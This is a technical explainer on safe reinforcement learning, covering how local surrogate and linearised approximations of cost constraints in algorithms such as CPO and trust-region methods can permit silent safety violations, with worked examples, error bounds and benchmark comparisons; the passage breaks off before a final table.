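# When local approximations of safety constraints break down far from the current policy

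## What a local approximation of a safety constraint is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Engineers use this method to teach robots to walk and grasp, and AI companies use it to shape language models that have already learned to predict text. The reward alone doesn't limit what the system may do to earn it, so safe reinforcement learning adds safety constraints, usually caps on some measure of harm, that the training procedure has to respect as the system changes. In practice, the procedure usually checks a local approximation of the constraint instead of the constraint itself. This approximation is a simpler quantity that closely matches the real one for small changes to the system but can be very inaccurate for large ones.

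### Policies, costs and limits

Training changes a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network. For a walking robot, the situation might be its joint angles and speeds, and the action a set of motor torques. For a language model, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token, which is a word or part of one.

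The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, or states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The constrained version, which goes back to Eitan Altman's work of 1999, adds one or more cost signals. A cost, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, might simply mark entry into an unsafe state, or it might measure damage. Run a policy π many times, total the costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on along each run, and average the totals. The result is the expected cost:

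J_C(π) = average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

Here γ is a discount factor, at most 1, which gives later steps less weight. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit.

According to *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, is 25. If each step in a forbidden zone counts as 1 towards the limit and there is no discounting, the robot may spend an average of up to 25 steps per run there. Safe RLHF, summarised in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), sets a similar limit for language models. One learned model scores answers for helpfulness and another for harmfulness, and the average harm score must stay under a threshold.

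A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still do harm in some runs. For example, a policy that incurs no cost in three runs out of four and a cost of 1 in the fourth has an expected cost of 0.25, which meets a limit of 0.25. Wagner and colleagues object that no positive limit makes sense when the cost stands for a robot hitting a person, so they set the limit to zero. They still need an approximation because they consider it infeasible to evaluate the expected cost of an arbitrary policy directly.

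### Why the true cost is expensive to check

At each update, the algorithm has data produced by the current policy. It can easily estimate that policy's cost by averaging the total costs of the recorded runs. But it is looking for a different policy, which has no recorded runs yet.

One remedy is to run every candidate policy. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, note that this can require prohibitive resources, and a single update may involve a search through many candidates. On a physical machine, running a policy to find out whether it is dangerous also exposes people to the danger.

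The other remedy is to reuse the old runs with new weights. Each recorded step has a likelihood ratio, which is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The product of these ratios over a run is the weight for that run's total cost. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but the products can become enormous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a guarantee for this method in which the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as C^H, where C is the largest single-step ratio and H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the data requirement grows by a factor of about 2.7 if C is 1.01 and nearly 14,000 if C is 1.1. Reweighting is therefore practical only for policies very close to the old one. Other methods avoid the exponential growth by learning to predict future costs from the old data, but Deshmukh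 and colleagues warn of high bias where the data cover too little of what the new policy would do.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted an algorithm that would keep a neural-network policy within its limits throughout training. They judged the exact update hard to implement because it requires the constraint value of policies that nobody has run, so they replaced the objective and the constraints with surrogates. A surrogate is an easily computed function that has the same value and gradient as the true function at the current policy.

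### The tangent and its error

"To first order" refers to the gradient, the list of rates at which a function changes as each parameter changes. If raising one network parameter by 0.01 raises expected cost by 0.002, and raising another by 0.01 lowers it by 0.001, the gradient is (0.2, −0.1). A first-order, or tangent, approximation treats these rates as constant. For a step of 0.1 in the first parameter and 0.05 in the second, it predicts that expected cost will rise by 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.015.

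The tangent leaves out the curvature because it treats the rates as constant, which they are not. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) states the usual bound on the resulting error. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the tangent is wrong by at most (L/2) × (step length)². The square of a short step is tiny compared with the step itself, so the paper treats the error as negligible when updates are small. With larger updates, the squared term makes the error grow quickly.

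A constraint with one variable can show the problem. Let x be the policy's distance from the current policy in some direction. Suppose the true expected cost is 0.1 + 0.1x + 0.5x² and the cost limit is 0.25. The tangent to the true cost at x = 0 is 0.1 + 0.1x.

| Step x | Tangent | True cost | Approximation error | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.005 | Yes, by both |
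| 0.4 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.080 | Yes, by both |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.500 | Only by the tangent |
| 1.5 | 0.250 | 1.375 | 1.125 | Only by the tangent |

The approximation error is the true value minus the surrogate's value, here 0.5x². When the step grows tenfold, from x = 0.1 to x = 1, the error grows a hundredfold. The true cost crosses the limit at about x = 0.46, but the tangent reaches it only at x = 1.5. If reward keeps rising with x, an optimiser that uses the tangent as its constraint will go to x = 1.5, where the true cost is five and a half times the limit. With curvature of the opposite sign, the tangent would be too high and the check would reject safe updates, which loses reward but isn't dangerous.

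A silent violation is an update that passes the check used in training but breaks the true constraint. In the example, every step between 0.46 and 1.5 is one. The check misses these violations because it compares only the approximation, 0.1 + 0.1x, with the limit of 0.25 and leaves out the 0.5x² term. At x = 1, the approximation is still 0.05 below the limit. More data from the old policy would give more precise estimates of the intercept and slope, both 0.1, but would not reduce the error from omitting 0.5x².

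Practical algorithms include a further check, but it has the same limitation. The method of Achiam and colleagues proposes a step, then shortens it until the surrogate constraint holds on the sampled data. This detects when the linear approximation differs from the surrogate, but not when the surrogate differs from the true cost. The same paper does prove a worst-case bound on how far a single update can exceed the constraint limit.

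A violation goes undetected only until the new policy runs. The next batch of data then gives a direct estimate of the policy's cost, and the algorithm can respond with an update aimed only at lowering it. How much this helps depends on where the batch is collected. Wagner and colleagues assume training in simulation or another controlled setting, where a violation does no damage. Achiam and colleagues use the example of an industrial arm that learns beside factory workers, and that arm would already have acted on the bad policy by the time the data arrived.

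Errors in the cost estimates used by the check can also make it unreliable. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) reports that existing algorithms often break their constraints by significant amounts during training, and identifies underestimates of future cost as a key factor. The one-variable example assumes that the current cost and its slope are known exactly. In real training both are estimated, so the check can pass a bad update even where curvature is slight.

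### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The approximation's error grows with the size of the step, so a training procedure needs a way to measure that size. The change in a network's parameters is a poor measure, because changes of the same size can alter behaviour a great deal or hardly at all. The usual measures compare the probabilities that the policies before and after the step assign to actions in the same situation.

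Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. For a list of possible actions, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the actions' probabilities. If a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 before an update and 0.8 after it, and complies otherwise, the total variation is 0.1.

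KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first distribution. It is zero when the distributions are equal. With the new policy first, the refusal example gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044. With the old policy first, it gives about 0.037. The order can make a much larger difference. If the old policy gave zero probability to something the new one sometimes does, the divergence with the new policy first is infinite.

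Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example, this bound is √(0.044/2), or about 0.15, and the actual total variation is 0.1. Achiam and colleagues need the inequality because their bounds on cost involve total variation, but they build on algorithms that limit KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.02, for instance, guarantees that no event in that situation has changed in probability by more than 0.1. Above a KL divergence of 2, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, because total variation can never be greater than 1.

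A limit on either measure defines a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the training procedure to rely on the surrogate. In the one-variable example, a trust region of |x| ≤ 0.1 would limit the error to 0.005. To apply such a limit across many situations, Achiam and colleagues average the divergence over the situations in the old policy's data, which leaves out any situation that only the new policy would reach.

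### The stand-ins, and what each is local to

Common local approximations differ in what they leave out. One estimates the new policy's cost from data collected under the old policy. It accounts for the new policy's choice of actions but keeps the old policy's state distribution, which is how often each state occurs. Another replaces this estimate with a linear approximation in the network's parameters, taken around the current policy.

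PPO (proximal policy optimization) and its descendant GRPO, the mainstream algorithms for language models, clip the likelihood ratio of each sampled token. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the objective gives no further incentive to push it outward. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats clipping as an approximation to a trust region, and Qi and colleagues show that it amounts to estimating total variation from a single token. A KL penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the divergence, which discourages the policy from straying. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies this penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors.

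It is often assumed that fine-tuning (further training a finished model on a new task) makes updates that stay orthogonal, or at right angles, to the parameter directions that matter for safety, which would leave safety unchanged to first order. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this is "false reassurance". A barrier function, a tool from control engineering, is non-negative on a safe set of states, and limiting how fast it may fall keeps the system inside that set. The survey by Kushwaha and colleagues cites the use of barrier functions to keep robots within motor limits during learning.

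The choice of anchor also matters for stand-ins that compare one policy with another. Clipping uses the current policy, which changes with every round of data collection. A KL penalty in language-model training usually uses a fixed, trusted reference model, most often the model from before reinforcement learning began. The two anchors are the same at the start of training and diverge as the current policy changes.

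A moving anchor updates the approximation as the policy changes. If the policy in the one-variable example has reached x = 0.4 and the algorithm draws a new tangent there, the slope is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The new tangent reaches the limit at x = 0.46, where the true cost is 0.252. The old tangent would have allowed x to reach 1.5. But a moving anchor doesn't limit the total distance from the starting point, so many small updates can add up to a large drift. A penalty for moving away from a fixed anchor discourages that drift but doesn't strictly limit it.

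He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, observe that a policy required to stay close to both the initial model and the current policy must remain in the overlap of two regions, and that this overlap shrinks as training moves the current policy away from the initial model. They consider this a defect because it excludes policies with high reward. They instead penalise distance from both, which is equivalent to using a single anchor between the two. On a helpfulness test, this raised the win rate against the initial model from about 81% to between 88% and 90%. But if the initial model is the standard for safe behaviour, the restriction they want to loosen may be the reason to have a fixed anchor.

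Developers don't always keep the reference policy fixed. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to training recipes, including DeepSeek's, that periodically reset the reference to the most recent policy. They also prove that a basic learning algorithm with a permanently fixed reference can take exponentially many steps to find good answers, and that resets avoid this problem. After a reset, however, the KL penalty measures distance from a policy that training produced rather than from the model the developers first chose to trust.

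## Scoring a new policy on the old policy's data

Achiam and colleagues build a surrogate for a new policy's cost by taking an exact formula and replacing the new policy's state distribution with the old policy's. This substitution causes all of the approximation error.

### An exact formula for the change in cost

The formula relies on a quantity called the advantage. Suppose the system is in state s and follows the old policy π from there on. Call its average remaining cost V(s). If it first takes a particular action a and only then follows π, call its average remaining cost Q(s, a). The advantage of the action is the difference:

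A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The name "advantage" comes from work on rewards, where a positive value is good. For costs, a positive advantage means the action leads to more harm than π's usual behaviour in that state. The average advantage of π's own actions is zero in every state, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over those actions.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the old policy's advantages are enough to give the exact performance of any other policy π′. They wrote about reward, but the algebra is the same for cost:

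J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average of A(s, a), with states and actions from π′)

The average is over the state distribution of π′, which weights step t of a run by (1 − γ)γᵗ so that the weights add up to 1. Dividing by 1 − γ converts the average to a discounted total. At γ = 0.99, this multiplies it by 100.

This result, the performance difference identity, has a short proof, which starts by adding up the discounted advantages of the actions taken in a run of π′. On average, the advantage at each step equals that step's cost, plus γ times V of the next state, minus V of the current state. In the sum, every V after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the run's total discounted cost minus V of the starting state, which averages to J_C(π′) − J_C(π). The proof doesn't assume that the two policies are similar, so the identity holds however far π′ is from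 π.

The identity requires the state distribution of π′. Estimating this distribution for every candidate policy is very demanding, according to *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021).

### Replacing the new states with the old ones

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, avoid this expense by averaging the same advantages over the states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues apply the method to costs:

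surrogate(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × (average of A(s, a), with states from π and actions from π′)

The algorithm can now score the new policy using only the old policy's data. For each recorded state and action, it estimates the action's advantage and multiplies it by one likelihood ratio to account for the new policy's different choice of actions. It doesn't need the product of ratios over a whole run.

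To find the error, let Ā(s) be the average advantage in state s when π′ chooses the action, and let d_π(s) and d_π′(s) be the shares of discounted time that the two policies spend in s. Subtracting the surrogate from the identity gives:

true cost − surrogate = 1/(1 − γ) × sum over all states of [d_π′(s) − d_π(s)] × Ā(s)

Both factors in the sum are zero when π′ equals π. The first is zero because the policies then visit the same states, and the second because the old policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. For a small step, each factor grows roughly in proportion to the step size, so their product grows roughly with the square of the step size. The surrogate therefore has the same value and gradient as the true cost at the current policy.

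In *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization*, Tang, Valko and Munos (2020) expand the exact performance difference in powers of the likelihood ratio minus 1. The surrogate is exactly the first-order term, in which the policy changes at one time step and stays the same at all the others. The second-order term multiplies the changes at two different time steps of the same run. The surrogate omits this term and all the higher ones, so it misses any harm that arises only when two decisions change together.

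### Two changes that are dangerous together

Consider an agent that makes two decisions. It first goes through a gate with probability p, and otherwise stays outside. If it goes through, it acts carelessly with probability q. Acting carelessly has a cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, the expected cost is pq.

The old policy has p = q = 0.01, which gives an expected cost of 0.0001. A proposed new policy has p = q = 0.5. The surrogate adds two contributions to the old cost:

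- At the gate, the probability of opening rises by 0.49. The surrogate assumes the old rate of carelessness behind it, so this adds 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049.
- Behind the gate, the probability of carelessness rises by 0.49. The old policy got there in only 1% of runs, so this adds 0.01 × 0.49 = 0.0049.

The surrogate therefore predicts a cost of 0.0099, while the true cost is 0.25. The difference, 0.2401, is 0.49 × 0.49, the product of the two changes. If the cost limit is 0.02, the new policy passes the check because its predicted cost is about half the limit, but its true cost is 12.5 times the limit.

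| p | q | Surrogate | True cost | Within the limit of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Yes, by both |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | Yes, by both |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | Yes, by both |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.2500 | Only by the surrogate |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0199 | 1.0000 | Only by the surrogate |

The surrogate is exact when only one of the two probabilities changes. But even a policy that always opens the gate and is always careless scores only 0.0199 on it, so every policy satisfies the surrogate constraint.

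Tang and colleagues propose adding higher-order terms to the surrogate. In this example, the second-order term would remove the whole error, but it is hard to estimate from the old data. It depends on runs in which the old policy both opened the gate and acted carelessly, which happens once in 10,000 runs. Each such run gets a weight of (0.5/0.01 − 1)², or 2,401. A batch of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a direct estimate of the term is then zero. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, higher orders approximate the objective more closely but can make the estimates noisier, and that in the limit they amount to full reweighting.

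### How an average distance discounts rare states

A trust region is meant to prevent large steps like this one, but it usually limits only the average KL divergence over the old policy's states. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.5 at each of the two decisions gives a KL divergence of about 1.61 at both, with the new policy as the first argument, so the average is also about 1.61. The change behind the gate contributes only about 0.016 of that average, because 99% of the states in the data are at the gate and 1% are behind it.

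A limit of 0.01 on the average would still block this update, because the change in p alone exceeds that limit many times over. The limit would restrict q much less. If p stays at 0.01, q can rise from 0.01 to about 0.36 in a single update without breaking the limit. If the limit applied to every state separately, q could rise only to about 0.027.

Schulman and colleagues started with a KL limit at every state, as their theory requires. They replaced it with a limit on the average, which they call a heuristic, because a separate constraint for each state made the problem impractical to solve. The two versions performed similarly in their experiments, but those experiments measured reward in simulated locomotion and Atari games. Similar average reward doesn't show that the average KL limit would prevent a rare, harmful change.

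At p = 0.01 and q = 0.36, the true cost is only 0.0036, so the agent is still within its limit of 0.02. The danger is that the next updates may raise p. A surrogate built at the new policy would add 0.36 to the estimated cost for each unit of increase in p, instead of 0.01. This would correct the earlier mistake, but only if the algorithm has observed what now happens behind the gate. In a batch of 100 runs, the agent has a 37% chance of never going through it.

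Kakade and Langford found the underlying problem in reward learning, where the usual performance measure is insensitive to changes at states the policy rarely visits, even when those states matter for what it does later. In one of their two-state examples, ordinary gradient learning reduced the long-run share of time in one state from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, leaving almost no data on that state. They recommend starting training runs from a wider range of states, which for the gate would mean starting some on the far side. Schulman and colleagues note that returning a system to chosen states is typically possible only in simulation.

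### The worst-case bound

The error formula has two factors, the shift in the state distribution and the average advantage Ā(s). Achiam and colleagues bound both to limit how far the true cost can exceed the surrogate.

The first bound concerns the shift. If the total variation between two policies is α in some state, their random choices can be paired so that they take the same action with probability 1 − α. Schulman and colleagues use this pairing in one of their proofs. With α = 0.07 in every state, two paired runs have a 48% chance of still being identical after 10 steps, and less than a 0.1% chance after 100. Once the runs separate, they may visit entirely different states. Achiam and colleagues instead use matrix algebra to prove that the sum of |d_π′(s) − d_π(s)| over all states is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the policies, averaged over the old policy's states.

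For the second factor, let ε be the largest absolute value of Ā(s) in any state. Multiplying the two bounds, and dividing by 1 − γ as the identity requires, gives:

J_C(π′) ≤ surrogate(π′) + 2γε/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation)

Pinsker's inequality then replaces the average total variation with the square root of half the average KL divergence. Suppose the algorithm limits this average KL divergence to δ and makes sure that the surrogate doesn't exceed the cost limit d. The true cost of the new policy then satisfies:

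J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)²

This is the worst-case violation for one update. It assumes exact advantages and exact averages, so errors from limited data come on top.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. But if the cost at each step is between 0 and 1, a run's discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the formula gives no information. To guarantee an excess of at most 1, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The average total variation between the policies could then be no more than 0.00005, which would barely change the agent's behaviour.

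In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. The permitted excess is then about 5,600 times ε, so it would stay below 10 only if ε were under 0.002.

Nobody knows ε before the update, because it depends on the new policy's actions and is a maximum over all states, including those missing from the data. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the smallest value certain to be large enough is 100, which raises the permitted excess to 140,000. In the gate example, ε is 0.49, and this maximum occurs behind the gate, where only one old run in 100 would reveal it.

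The formula also makes the error look larger for small steps than it is. With ε held fixed, the permitted excess falls only in proportion to √δ, which is a first-order rate. But ε itself shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, because Ā(s) is at most twice the largest advantage in state s times the total variation there. Substituting this gives a second factor of total variation and makes the bound second order, as in the theorem by Schulman and colleagues:

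error ≤ 4γ · A_max/(1 − γ)² × (largest total variation in any state)²

Here A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. If A_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, a total variation of at most 0.005 in every state guarantees an error of at most 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL limit of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ ensures this. That limit is roughly 10,000 times larger than the one from the other formula, but it must hold in every state instead of on average.

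### What a vacuous bound implies

A bound is vacuous if it allows more than could possibly happen, like a permitted excess of 1,400 when total costs can't exceed 100. A vacuous bound shows only that this proof can't rule out a large error, so the surrogate may still be accurate. For the error to reach the bound, changes in behaviour would have to shift the state distribution as much as possible, towards states where the new policy's actions are much worse than the old policy's. In practice, many changes have short-lived effects, and harmful and harmless shifts partly cancel. The simulated robots of Achiam and colleagues stayed close to their cost limits even though the bound allowed a very large excess.

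Large errors are still possible. Kakade and Langford give a sharper bound for a policy that follows the old policy most of the time and another policy at randomly chosen steps. If it follows the other policy on 7% of steps, γ is 0.99, and the other policy's largest average advantage is 1, the surrogate's error is at most about 12. They also report that one can construct a two-state example in which the bound is exact for every mixing rate. An error of 12 is far below 1,400, but it would exceed many realistic cost limits by itself.

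Other authors have tightened the general bound. Metelli and colleagues replace ε with half the difference between the highest and lowest values of Ā(s). If Ā(s) ranges from 0 to 1, this halves the permitted excess from 1,400 to 700. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a measure of how long the effect of a disturbance lasts. In a two-state system where the influence of the present state halves at every step, with γ = 0.99, the factor falls from 100 to about 2 and the permitted excess falls from 1,400 to about 28.

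This refinement helps least with irreversible damage. If a machine breaks with probability 0.001 at each step and then stays broken, the factor is about 91, almost as large as before. The factor also depends on how the system behaves under the new policy, so, like ε, it is unknown in advance.

The original bounds are weakest at the discount factors that practitioners prefer. Zhang and Ross (2021) prove in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that as γ approaches 1, the lower bound on the change in average reward per step goes to minus infinity, while the true change stays finite. Dai and Gluzman point out that trust-region algorithms work best in experiments when γ is close to 1, and that published experiments use values of 0.99 and 0.995. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fibration Policy Optimization* that at γ = 1, the setting for language models,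 the trust region with a guarantee of improvement contains only the old policy. They add that a larger trust region may still be useful, but that this theory can't be used to choose its size. Qi and colleagues derive replacement bounds for language models that stay finite at γ = 1.

Schulman and colleagues found that following their theory exactly would make the steps very small, so they limited KL divergence to a δ they chose themselves. Achiam and colleagues did the same for the same reason. Their δ of 0.01 is about two million times the value that guarantees an excess of at most 1 in the example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. The case for such settings is therefore empirical. Trust-region updates have usually improved reward, but this is weak evidence about states the training runs seldom reached.

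## Linearised cost constraints in constrained policy optimization

The surrogate that Achiam and colleagues use can be evaluated without running a candidate policy, but it is still a complicated function of a neural network's thousands of parameters, and optimizing with it directly can be impractical. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), therefore replaces the surrogate with its linear approximation at the current policy. This reduces the computation needed for each update but adds a second approximation to the one the surrogate already makes.

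### How CPO computes an update

Each update starts with a batch of runs under the current policy. From this batch, CPO estimates four quantities:

- g, the gradient of the surrogate reward
- b, the gradient of the surrogate cost
- c, the current policy's expected cost minus the cost limit, which is negative when the policy is within the limit
- H, the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly KL divergence grows as the parameters move in each direction

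With Δ as the change in parameters and δ as the KL limit, CPO solves this problem:

maximise g·Δ, subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The reward and cost terms are linear. The KL term is quadratic because KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the current policy, which makes the second-order term in its expansion the largest for small steps.

The problem has thousands of unknowns, but an equivalent problem, its dual, has only two when there is one cost constraint. These are a multiplier λ for the KL limit and a multiplier ν for the cost limit, and Achiam and colleagues give an explicit formula for both. The proposed step is then:

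Δ = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − νb)

The multiplier ν works as a price, the amount of reward that CPO will give up to avoid one unit of predicted cost.

Take a policy with two parameters, where H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.005, so steps can be at most 0.1 long. Let g = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), and let the current cost be 0.02 below the limit. Without the cost constraint, the best step would be about 0.071 in each parameter, and the predicted cost would exceed the limit by 0.051. CPO instead moves 0.02 in the first parameter and 0.098 in the second, with λ at about 10.2 and ν at about 0.80. The predicted gain in reward falls from 0.141 to 0.118. The linear approximation puts the new policy exactly on the cost limit, so if it underestimates the cost even slightly, the true cost is over the limit.

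Sometimes no permitted step satisfies the cost constraint. In the example, a step of length 0.1 can lower the predicted cost by at most 0.1. A policy that is 0.05 over the limit can still get back in one update, with some of the step left over for reward. A policy that is 0.2 over cannot. In that case CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and uses the whole trust region to lower the cost:

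Δ = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) · H⁻¹b

In the example, this is a move of −0.1 in the first parameter and none in the second.

### What the line search tests

CPO runs a backtracking line search before it applies a proposed step. The search tests the step against the surrogate cost constraint and the KL limit, and shortens it if it fails. The implementation that Belouadah and colleagues used allows up to 15 attempts.

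The search evaluates the surrogate itself instead of its tangent, so it can catch errors from linearisation but not the error from using the old policy's states. In the gate example, the policy with p = q = 0.5 would pass the cost test, and only the KL test could reject it.

The line search also reuses the batch that CPO used to compute the step. If that batch contains unusually few harmful events, the estimate of the current cost is too low in both the step calculation and the line search's check.

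### Four sources of error

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) identifies three sources of error in CPO's calculation: sampling, Taylor expansion and the approximate inversion of the Fisher matrix. These add to the error from the state shift, which is already present in the surrogate.

Sampling error depends on the number of runs in a batch. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, collected 100,000 time steps per update for their four-legged robot in runs of up to 500 steps, or about 200 full-length runs. If the total cost varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10, the estimated average would typically be off by about 0.7. They also tried updates with 500 time steps, 1% of what they had used before on the same tasks, and both reward and cost fluctuated more.

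The Taylor error is the gap between the surrogate and its tangent, together with the corresponding gap for the KL limit.

The third error comes from H⁻¹. For a network with 5,000 parameters, H has 25 million entries, and inverting it at every update would take a lot of computation. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b iteratively. If the iterations stop too early, the step points in the wrong direction.

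Yang and colleagues' Grid task rewards a traffic-light controller for high throughput but limits how long a light may stay red. One version of their constrained algorithm broke the limit more than TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which ignored the limit. The Fisher matrix was ill-conditioned, meaning that the policy was far more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others, and 10 iterations weren't enough to find an accurate direction for lowering the cost. With 20 iterations, the direction was more accurate and the violations decreased.

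That algorithm has no line search. CPO's line search could shorten a step like this but couldn't change its direction. According to Zhang and colleagues, CPO's errors force it to take additional recovery steps, which don't always work well, and sometimes to backtrack on updates, which wastes samples.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the agent earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay within a region narrower than that circle. In Gather, it collects green apples and must avoid red bombs. They ran every combination except the humanoid on Gather, with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the others.

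The main comparison was with primal-dual optimization, which also puts a price ν on cost but carries it over from one update to the next:

new ν = max(0, old ν + learning rate × (measured cost − limit))

CPO recalculates ν at each update. It held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the point-mass tasks and close to it in the others. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or undershot on the way. On Circle, the ant's cost was roughly acceptable until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350. The cost then spiked because ν couldn't rise fast enough. Starting ν at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce reward.

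Fixed penalties were even harder to set. For the ant on the Circle task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to massive constraint violations, while with a penalty of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward.

Most of these runs used cost shaping. A learned model estimates the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and CPO constrains the sum of this probability and the actual cost. The probability is never negative, so adding it leaves a margin below the cost limit. It also gives the algorithm a signal before any harm occurs, which helps when harmful events are rare.

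For every task except the point mass on Gather, the published cost curves show that CPO kept this shaped cost close to the limit. The actual cost was no higher than the shaped cost. In a separate test that measured the actual cost, shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. Without shaping, CPO exceeded the limit only slightly.

Yang and colleagues later ran CPO with and without the line search, at a KL limit of 0.01. Without it, reward varied more between runs, especially for the point mass on Circle, but the policies reached the cost limit slightly sooner. If the line search had been preventing many violations, removing it should have raised costs. The authors suggest that the line search mainly makes the steps smaller, which steadies training but slows the return to the limit after a violation. They expect it to matter less with a smaller KL limit.

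### What later benchmarks measured

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a shared set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. Robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes at the start of every run. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, which adjust ν gradually, as in primal-dual optimization. They averaged the results over 18 tasks with three seeds each.

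"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measured how far each method exceeded the cost limit, as a share of the excess for unconstrained PPO. CPO's excess was 59% of PPO's, against 1.8% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 2.6% for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO also earned more reward, 78% of what unconstrained PPO earned, against 33% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 24% for PPO-Lagrangian. The paper, co-written by CPO's lead author, called CPO's poor performance surprising.

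A plausible explanation is that CPO can repeat the same error at every update. Suppose that the true cost is always 2 higher than predicted and the limit is 25. An update predicted to bring the cost to 25 brings it to 27. The next update is predicted to lower the cost by 2, but the cost stays at 27. A Lagrangian method keeps raising ν while the measured cost is above 25, so the same error doesn't leave it permanently over the limit.

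More recent results are less one-sided. Belouadah and colleagues tested a dozen algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives average costs near the end of training for seven of their nine tasks. CSPO is their own method.

| Task | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 | 25.5 | 18.0 |
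| Hopper | 28.1 | 22.6 | 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| PointButton | 25.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 26.8 | 24.0 |
| CarButton | 33.3 | 25.8 | 23.4 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on four of these tasks, by as much as a third on CarButton. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on three, by less than 2 each time, though its cost on another task, Swimmer, was 30.5.

*SteinGate* (2026) reports that CPO's costs stayed close to or above the limit on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, and that those of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian persistently exceeded it. Differences in tuning may partly explain the disagreement over Lagrangian methods. Belouadah and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian could be too cautious when ν started high and could break the limit for long periods when it started low.

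With a limit of zero, the ranking from 2019 reverses. Wagner and colleagues obtained these average costs:

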